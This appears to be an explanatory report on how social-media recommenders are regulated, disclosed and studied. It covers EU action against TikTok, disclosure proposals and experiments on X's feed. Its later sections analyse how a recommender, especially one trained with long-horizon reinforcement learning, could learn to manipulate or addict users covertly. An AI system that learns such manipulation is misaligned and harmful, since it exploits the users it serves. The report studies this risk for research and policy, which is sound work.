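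Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials told journalists this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials also said that TikTok had identified some of the problems in its own risk assessments. The finding is provisional, and TikTok can examine the Commission's evidence and respond. TikTok called the February findings "categorically false", according to Stokel-Walker (2026) in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's worldwide turnover, or about $11 billion if turnover reached the $186 billion that the company reportedly hoped for in 2025.

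In the leaked document from 2021, TikTok's engineers treated too much similar content as a problem because bored users leave, whereas the Commission is concerned that some users keep watching it. Both could be right about different people. A penalty on similar content that stops a food lover from getting bored may do too little for a teenager who keeps watching videos about sadness.

### Chinese and American rules

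Since March 2022, China has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that can influence public opinion. A company must file within ten working days of launching the service. The filing includes the algorithm's name, type and area of use, a safety assessment report, and the text the company intends to make public. The rules also forbid algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending.

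The registry's "type" categories describe what an algorithm does, such as personalised recommendation, ranking, search filtering or generating content, not how it was trained. Kuaishou's RL retention system and an ordinary supervised ranker would therefore belong in the same category. Matt Sheehan and Sharon Du of the Carnegie Endowment, who studied the registry in 2022, found that companies tell the government much more than appears in the public entries. Chinese officials may therefore know how a feed's algorithm is trained, while the public has to rely on the companies' papers.

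Government pressure can still bring out more. In 2025, after an official campaign against harmful algorithms, TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin published an account of its recommender. Douyin said it ranks videos by multiplying the predicted probability of each action by that action's value, much like the formula leaked four years earlier. Again, outsiders can't tell from the formula alone how the recommender was trained.

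In the United States, California and New York have passed laws that restrict "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. Both laws define these feeds mainly by their use of information about the user or the user's device. A personalised feed counts whether it is myopic or plans ahead, so neither law requires a company to name its training method. California is still defending its law in court, and in October 2026 its attorney general told a federal appeals court that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive" (MediaPost, *California To Court*, 2026).

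This approach is easier for regulators to enforce because they only have to establish that a feed is personalised. A ban on long-horizon RL would be much harder to enforce, because a company could switch to a supervised ranker that does the same job.

### Who ends up knowing

People outside a company can learn things about its recommender that never become public. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial. The federal court district that includes Oakland, where the states' case against Meta began, has a model confidentiality order for sensitive cases. It lets the other side's lawyers and experts read source code on a secure computer without internet access and take limited printouts. An expert who found a discount factor in the code could use it in a confidential report but couldn't publish it. The public would learn of it only if a lawyer used it in open court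 or a judge unsealed the report.

Meta's August settlement creates another group of insiders by requiring an independent auditor with access to Meta's staff, systems, raw data and internal communications where needed to check that Meta is keeping its promises. California's announcement, quoted in OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026), calls this "expansive access". The auditor reports to a committee of up to six attorneys general's offices, and EPIC, a privacy organisation, says the audits will continue for five years.

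Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute told Bansal and Hendrix that the states would apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so the public would probably not see the data. Meta promised to let teenagers switch to a chronological feed, to hide like counts by default and to limit use at night. An auditor can check all of these without finding out how Meta trains the default feed. According to Scientific American, the settlement also sets up a foundation to study teenagers' well-being online. The foundation might eventually publish more than the auditor.

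A regulator's silence is weak evidence that a platform doesn't use reinforcement learning. The Commission has published only outlines of its evidence, and it has to protect business secrets even in a final decision. It might therefore not disclose a finding that TikTok rewards its recommender for return visits, even though that would strengthen a case about addictive design. Officials may also have seen no need to ask about this.

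### The Georgetown proposals

Moehring and colleagues propose that platforms disclose all the data that goes into a ranking, the predictions or other values in the formula, and the approximate weight of each. To reduce objections about trade secrets, platforms would give the quartile of each weight instead of the number. Outsiders would lose some detail, because two responses in the top quartile could have very different weights, such as the 20 and 5 that X gives to copied links and replies.

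Moehring and colleagues also want platforms to publish the metrics used to judge their recommender teams. This would expose incentives that a description of training can miss. If a team's bonuses depend on how many people return within a week, its engineers have a reason to aim for return visits even if their ranker is myopic. Moehring and colleagues recommend independent audits because a platform could publish one set of metrics and use another.

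Their third proposal is long holdout experiments. A platform would freeze the product for a randomly chosen group of users for at least 12 months, apart from urgent safety fixes, while everyone else got the usual updates. It would start a new group each year and publish the results, including how many people in each group still used the platform daily after one, six and twelve months, how satisfied they were, and measures of harm or well-being. An auditor would check that the platform hadn't let the frozen version decay to make the new one look better, for example by failing to retrain its models.

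Most experiments last days or weeks, so a change that annoys people at first but satisfies them later can look like a failure. A change that people later tire of can also look like a success, as extra notifications did in Facebook's experiment. Long holdouts, which withhold a feature from some users for an extended period, would reveal both problems. Meta has withheld advertisements this way for years, Twitter has done the same with personalised feeds, and both have shared results.

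Outsiders would learn less about RL from a yearly holdout. Suppose that after 12 months 62% of ordinary users still visit daily, compared with 60% of the frozen group. Those two percentage points are the combined effect of perhaps hundreds of changes. To measure the contribution of one change, such as a switch to long-horizon training, the platform would need a second holdout that left out only that change. The proposed surveys matter because higher retention could come from better recommendations or from stronger habits.

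Under the proposals, companies wouldn't have to name their training methods, and the list of values wouldn't always reveal them. For example, a list might have used the word "engagement" for both the myopic and the long-horizon prediction in YouTube's SlateQ test. Companies would provide most of the missing information if they also disclosed which later behaviour counts in the training labels or rewards, and how long after a recommendation it still counts.

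### The companies' case against wider disclosure

Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta data analyst told Tennessee's jury the company should keep research internal because a famous leak had shown the analyst how it could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented".

The 2021 Facebook documents offer some support for this. One much-quoted slide said that 32% of teenage girls felt Instagram made them feel worse when they felt bad about their bodies. Meta objected that the figure applied only to girls who already felt bad about their bodies, and that some of the research behind the coverage involved as few as 40 teenagers. The figure does not mean that Instagram harmed a third of all girls.

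When a company keeps its research private, outsiders can't check its interpretation of the results. In November 2025, Reuters reported on a court filing in which plaintiffs said that Meta had stopped a study after people who gave up Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it stopped the study because the method was flawed. Outsiders would need the study's design and data to judge whether that was a good reason.

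Companies also object when governments compel disclosure. X challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they handle categories such as hate speech, and in 2024 a US appeals court ruled that the law probably violated the right to free speech. Moehring and colleagues kept their main proposals narrow partly because of such legal limits. They also accept that a team's metrics can reveal plans for an unreleased product, and suggest exceptions for those cases. In 2025, X refused to give French prosecutors its recommendation algorithm, arguing that the experts who would examine it were biased against the company. Using a neutral expert under a confidentiality order would largely answer that objection.

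The worry that disclosures will be misread does apply to training methods, as Roose's phrase "long-term addiction machine" showed. A company invites such descriptions when it discloses only that it uses "reinforcement learning". If YouTube's spokesman had also told Roose the horizon (how far ahead the system counts rewards), readers could have judged the phrase for themselves.

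## What can be said about manipulation when the architecture is unknown?

Outsiders can test whether a feed changes its users, and whether the change harms them, without knowing how engineers trained it. It is much harder to tell whether training rewarded the feed for changing people. Most definitions of manipulation involve both questions to some degree. Experiments suggest that X's feed shifted some political opinions in 2023, while experiments on Facebook, Instagram and an imitation of YouTube found no such effect. None of these experiments shows whether a platform used reinforcement learning (RL).

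### Four parts of a manipulation claim

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan, Ashton and Krueger describe four axes along which definitions of manipulation differ: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are mainly interested in manipulation that a system learns without its designers wanting it. Suppose a feed shows a man betting videos and he becomes a keen gambler:

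| Axis | Question | What an outsider needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Would making him keener on betting earn the feed more reward in training? | The reward, the horizon and the rest of the training set-up |
| Intent | Would the feed stop showing the videos if they no longer made him keener? | Access to the model, or an experiment that changes the videos' effect |
| Covertness | Does he know how the feed is influencing him? | His answers, and a true account of the feed to check them against |
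| Harm | Is he worse off than he would have been without the videos? | A comparison group, and a view of what counts as worse off |

A recommender's incentive to manipulate users depends mostly on information that platforms keep secret. Knowing that a feed uses RL doesn't establish that incentive, because the reward might cover only the next click. Outsiders can measure one relevant factor, how easily recommendations change people. If a system can barely influence its users, manipulating them would add little to its reward.

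On the second axis, a system has intent if observers can understand it as "engaging in a reasoning or planning process" about how its behaviour affects some objective. This doesn't imply awareness. The definition is meant to separate systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful recommendation made while trying items at random. One set of criteria the paper discusses requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw it and benefited from it. A feed always has alternatives, and a platform can usually observe whether someone comes back. To check foresight, outsiders would need access to the model or the kind of experiment that Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent suggests, and they can't run such an experiment on a live platform.

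Researchers can study covertness by asking users what they think a feed is doing, but they can't tell whether the answers are right without knowing what it does. Secrecy also makes a feed more covert, since people can't knowingly accept a feed that is trained to bring them back if nobody has told them about the training. According to the paper, influence that someone knows about and agrees to is persuasion. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) accepts covertness as a useful proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely. For example, a person may know what autoplay is for and still fail to stop watching. Computer Weekly's *Platforms must shoulder burden of proof for social media design* cites a US survey in which half of adults aged 18 to 27 wished TikTok had never existed, and many of them presumably knew how strongly it held their attention.

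Harm is the easiest of the four to study from outside. One definition compares how a person fares overall with how they would have fared without the recommendation, and researchers can estimate the difference by experiment, whatever the training method. They still have to decide which changes are bad and choose a baseline, which might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or no platform at all. Carroll, Chan and their co-authors suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month and, later, whether they approve of how they have changed. The second question can miss harm, because someone whom a feed has turned into a conspiracy theorist may approve of the change.

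Whether a recommender harms people is a separate question from whether it has an incentive to change them. A myopic ranker may make people angrier as a side effect, which is harmful even though nothing in its training rewards lasting anger. An RL system that chooses maths exercises has an incentive to change what students believe, and would be useless without it.

### X's feed and political opinions

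*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports the best evidence that a live feed changes opinions. In the summer of 2023, without X's help, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers could therefore measure the effects of turning the algorithm on and of turning it off, by comparing users who switched feeds with similar users who did not.

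| Outcome | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 points | −1.6 points (not significant) |
| Shared Republican policy priorities, such as crime and immigration | +4.7 points | +0.9 points (not significant) |
| Thought the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 point (not significant) |
| Did not view Volodymyr Zelensky positively | +7.4 points | −0.8 points (not significant) |
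| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 points | +0.2 points (not significant) |

Switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the policy and news questions, enough to take someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to roughly the 55th. The switch had no detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one.

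The algorithm probably had its effect through the accounts that people followed. Gauthier and colleagues used a browser extension to compare the first 100 posts in the algorithmic and chronological feeds. Conservative posts were 2.9 percentage points more common in the algorithmic feed, and posts from news organisations were 15.5 points less common. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists. By the end, even in their chronological feeds, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 points higher than in the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

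Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has lasting effects because people keep following these accounts after they turn it off. They inferred this from long-standing users of the algorithmic feed, whose opinions did not detectably change when they left it. They did not switch the same people on and then off again. The null result is still informative because it comes from 3,759 people, three times as many as the switching-on result. The reported p-value implies a change on the index of between about −0.03 and +0.06 standard deviations, whereas a full reversal would have been −0.12.

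People who choose a chronological feed may differ from those who don't, which is the study's weak point. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits made little difference, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits such as a desire for control. Perhaps the algorithm never influenced the people who were content to use it. Switching the algorithm on for chronological users and then off again would help settle the question.

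Even with that doubt, the experiment shows that a deployed recommender shifted users' preferences. Whether the shift was harmful depends partly on one's politics, and the results don't show whether X's training rewarded it.

### Do replies show what people want?

A second study of X, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compares what people value with what the feed promotes. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, then checked which of those posts the "For you" feed was more likely to show.

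The researchers measured agreement by rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. People's own values had a correlation of 0.30 with those in posts from accounts they followed, and −0.15 with those the feed promoted. People therefore tended to follow accounts that shared their values, and X tended to pick out posts from those accounts that expressed values those people cared about less. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the figure for Republicans was slightly positive.

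Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was −0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. In 2023, Twitter weighted a predicted reply 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so someone who replied to a post to disagree with it could expect to see more posts they disagreed with. But the data on people's own engagement covers only 961 actions by 149 people, and if 6.8% of those were replies, as in the reported total, there were only about 65 replies. The researchers say future work must test the explanation causally.

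*Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, goes further than the paper itself. According to the summary, users engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they find agreeable. In the paper, more than nine in ten actions were likes or reposts, and these went mostly to posts that matched people's values.

Earlier work on Twitter supports the broader point that engagement is a poor guide to what people want. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* reports that users only slightly preferred the tweets in their engagement-based feed to those in a chronological one. They were less likely to prefer the political tweets the algorithm chose, even though Twitter's internal tests showed that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform.

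A supervised ranker could produce manipulative behaviour. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* describes how a recommender might learn that angry or sensational language predicts engagement and then favour it, without planning beyond the present recommendation. The paper treats this as some evidence that real systems may already have learned manipulative behaviour, though it notes that the supply of and demand for such posts also play a part.

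### Experiments that found little

The best-known null result comes from an experiment on Facebook and Instagram. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved consenting users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content. After three months, the users' polarisation, political knowledge and other key attitudes had not changed significantly.

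Meta changed the ordinary feed while this experiment was running. Courthouse News reports that the company introduced 63 emergency "break glass" measures at the start of November 2020 to rank untrustworthy election news lower. Researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst estimated that the revised algorithm cut users' views of misinformation by at least 24%. For part of the study, people who kept the algorithmic feed therefore had a version that ranked untrustworthy news lower than usual.

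In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building their own video site, which was modelled on YouTube and used recommendations collected from it. They tested 8,883 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos about gun control or the minimum wage, choosing each one after the first from four recommendations. Either three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, or the four were split evenly between the two sides. In the fourth experiment, the researchers assigned people to sequences of videos that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme.

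The slanted recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no substantial effect on their political attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that half an hour in a rabbit hole radicalises the average viewer. Liu and colleagues say their results do not rule out effects from long exposure or on small, vulnerable groups.

The second exception matters for RL because a system that learns whom it can influence may influence only a few people. In Williams and colleagues' chatbot experiments, only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. If a feed moved 2% of its users by one standard deviation and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 0.02 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

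Changing a feed for longer doesn't necessarily produce a large effect either. In a six-month experiment on Facebook, X and Reddit, Stray and colleagues found that their alternative rankings reduced affective polarisation by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap in warmth between the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points, equal to two and a half years of its recent average growth in the United States. They found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news, and people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The researchers expect a platform could achieve more, because they could not change the mobile apps or the incentives of people who post.

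Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* why removing a feed may reveal little about its earlier effects. If people who had used the language app Duolingo for years stopped for a week, they would remain almost as fluent, but that wouldn't mean the app had taught them nothing. Effects can also spread beyond the people in an experiment. In one Facebook experiment, a message about voting produced about 60,000 extra votes among those who saw it and another 280,000 through their friends.

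These are good reasons not to treat Guess and colleagues' result as proof that Facebook's algorithm never polarised anyone, but they are not evidence that it did. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that interactions between people can also dampen or reverse an effect.

### One effect, several possible causes

At least three explanations fit the shift in opinion on X. A myopic ranker could have caused it by accident. Activists' posts get strong reactions, so the ranker shows them, and some users follow the activists and keep seeing their posts for months. This is the simplest explanation because Twitter's published formula from a few months earlier was a weighted sum of predicted responses.

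Staff could also have caused it on purpose, by changing a weight or promoting certain accounts. Gauthier and colleagues note that results may depend on the preferences of a platform's owner. But they also cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the platform. The direction of the effect is therefore only weak evidence of a deliberate choice by Musk.

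Long-horizon RL is the third possibility. Following a new account gives someone another reason to come back, so a system rewarded for later visits could learn to show posts that lead people to follow more accounts. Engineers could get the same result without RL by launching whichever version of the ranker kept people on X longest. The experiment found more engagement, more follows and some change in opinion, which all of these explanations predict.

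### Four common inferences

A platform's use of RL is a serious reason to suspect manipulation, but it doesn't establish it. RL finds behaviour that earns reward, a long enough horizon creates some incentive to influence people, and a large platform gives the system billions of chances to learn how. Kuaishou's retention system fits this description. Manipulation also requires that recommendations can change people enough to matter, that the system has learned to exploit this, and that the influence is covert or harmful. If each of these had a 70% chance given the ones before it (an invented figure), the chance of all three would be 34%. Carroll treated the first two as open questions in the abstract of the 2023 talk. The argument about long horizons does not apply to an RL system whose reward covers only the present recommendation, as OneRec's appears to.

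A platform can manipulate people without RL, so a lack of evidence for RL doesn't rule out manipulation. A ranker can exploit anger one post at a time, and employees can design a feed to exploit people without a learning algorithm. RL has been shown for YouTube in 2019 and for Kuaishou. Doubt about RL is more reasonable for a platform like Instagram, where leaks and lawsuits have produced thousands of pages and no public sign of an RL feed. A sceptic can fairly add that a serious accusation needs evidence, but lawyers and leakers were mostly looking for something else, so they could easily have missed RL.

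The argument "we cannot know, so we should assume the worst" appeals to people who have watched companies withhold the evidence that would settle the question. If uncertainty always counts in a company's favour, the company benefits from maintaining it. This is a sound reason for caution, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* concludes that people should not wait for certainty before taking precautions.

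Assuming the worst is not a sound way to judge a particular feed, because outsiders do know some things, including the published rewards of several systems and the results of the experiments above. Assuming the worst of every platform also removes a reason to disclose anything, since an honest company would look no better than a secretive one. Nor does it show which precautions are worth taking, which depends on how likely manipulation is and how much harm the precaution itself causes. Suppose a precaution would prevent 20 units of harm if a feed is manipulative and none otherwise. If the precaution causes 1 unit of harm, it is worth taking when the chance of manipulation is above 5%. If it causes 10, the chance must be above 50%. Weak evidence might therefore justify an independent audit but not a ban on personalised feeds, especially as the chronological alternative showed Facebook's users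 more untrustworthy content.

The last of the four inferences, that only effects matter and the architecture does not, is the best. A feed that keeps a teenager awake does the same harm whether or not its recommender is myopic. Outsiders can also measure effects, and a rule about effects is harder to evade than a ban on RL. The inference is nearly right for deciding whether people have been harmed, but it fails for predicting what the next version will do, choosing a remedy or deciding who is to blame.

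### Who should have to prove what?

Some critics want companies to prove that their products are safe. Ravi Iyer, a former Meta employee who now runs the Psychology of Technology Institute at the University of Southern California, told a committee of British MPs in June 2026 that the harms to children were clear enough to presume platforms unsafe. Computer Weekly reports that Iyer would let companies rebut that presumption by showing that they had removed design features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and engagement-based ranking.

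Companies could meet that standard, unlike a demand to prove that a feed harms nobody. But most of the features are visible to users, and a platform could remove infinite scroll and autoplay and still train its ranker to bring people back. Showing that it had removed engagement-based ranking would require evidence about the ranker's reward, which a list of visible features doesn't provide.

Platforms tend to put the burden of proof on their accusers. When Guess and colleagues' study appeared alongside three others, Clegg (2023), then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that there was "little evidence" that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. The word "alone" makes this claim easy to defend, since hardly anyone thinks that a feed is the only cause of political hatred.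 Just Security's *The Meta Studies* accused the company of a "self-serving distortion of the results" and complained that much of the press had repeated it. Meta does deserve credit for giving outside researchers access that few platforms have matched.

Amy Orben and J. Nathan Matias argue in *Science* that research on technology is stuck in a cycle, according to the University of Cambridge. Companies leave safety research to outsiders who lack money and data, the outsiders can't produce strong causal evidence in time, and governments struggle to regulate without it. Matias said that some executives had allegedly refused to pay for safety research until they saw certain kinds of causal evidence, which they also declined to fund.

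Orben and Matias propose that policymakers set a threshold of "minimum viable evidence" for testing a remedy, and lower it for companies that obstruct independent research or hide their own safety tests. Panels of experts or affected members of the public could set the threshold. Lowering it for secretive companies gives them a reason to be open, which a blanket presumption of guilt does not. The lower threshold applies only to trying out a remedy and does not determine whether a company has done anything wrong.

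The fairest arrangement would require companies to produce the evidence, but leave the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a particular feed manipulates people. Companies hold the training rewards and the results of long experiments, and can supply them far more easily than outsiders can reconstruct them. If a company refused to supply these records, regulators could reasonably draw a conclusion from the refusal, unless the company had a better explanation, such as users' privacy.

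Regulators would also have to specify how large an effect they care about, because no experiment can show that an effect is exactly zero. A company could show, for example, that its feed changes sleep by less than five minutes a night, both on average and among the heaviest users.

### When the mechanism matters

A recommender's past effects are a poor guide to what a stronger system would do unless people know what caused them. Suppose X's feed promotes angry posts because it gives replies too much weight. A more accurate model would find such posts more reliably, but its effects would probably be of the same kind. A stronger long-horizon RL system might have new kinds of effects. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* observes that a recommender can't make someone addicted in a single step, but a capable enough one could move them toward addiction over many steps. A 2020 study that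 found no manipulation therefore offers little reassurance about such a system, particularly if the recommender it tested was myopic.

The choice of remedy also depends on the cause:

| Cause of the harm | A remedy that fits | A remedy that might miss |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic ranker that favours angry replies | Give those replies less weight | Shorten the horizon, which is already minimal |
| Long-horizon RL | Shorten the horizon, or penalise shifts in taste | Reduce one weight while still rewarding later visits |
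| Engineers keeping whichever version holds users longest | Change the measures that decide what to launch | Rewrite the training code |
| Deliberate choice by staff | Rules on conduct, with audits and penalties | Restrict the training method |

X is an example of the first row. Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, responded to Epstein and colleagues' paper by confirming that the feed had once favoured replies. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying that the reply predictor was the largest cause of "ragebait" (posts designed to provoke anger). In July 2026, X gave the predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which Bier said had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The "15x" may refer to the extra 15 that X's August code adds to the weight on some replies between mutual followers.

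Bier published no data, so outsiders can't check the size of the improvement. But the remedy shows why it helps to know the mechanism. Epstein and colleagues could see from outside that the feed diverged from its users' values, and they guessed that replies were the reason. People who could see the separate predictors could change the weight on the one responsible without changing the rest of the feed. If X had trained the whole feed to maximise visits over the next month, changing that weight might have achieved much less, because other provocative posts could still have increased visits.

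Knowing the mechanism also helps to assign responsibility. In finance, American regulators must show that market manipulation was intentional, while British regulators need not. US consumer law mostly doesn't require proof of intent for deceptive practices, but courts still give it weight. Some courts would therefore give more weight to an email ordering engineers to promote a politician than to evidence that a ranker nobody had examined had promoted the same politician.

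Staff are still responsible for a system's behaviour even if the system learned it by itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* states that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers. What staff knew, and when, also matters. Bier wrote that "we were aware that angry replies were causing people to see more" of such content. Once staff knew this, X could no longer call the effect an accident.

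With long-horizon RL, engineers might not know how their system was bringing people back. The paper mentions a standard for human manipulators, proposed by Marcia Baron, that would still cover them. Under this standard, people can manipulate others without being aware of any intent to do so, provided that they intend to achieve an aim and are reckless about how they achieve it. A company that rewarded return visits for years without checking how its recommender produced them would probably meet this standard.
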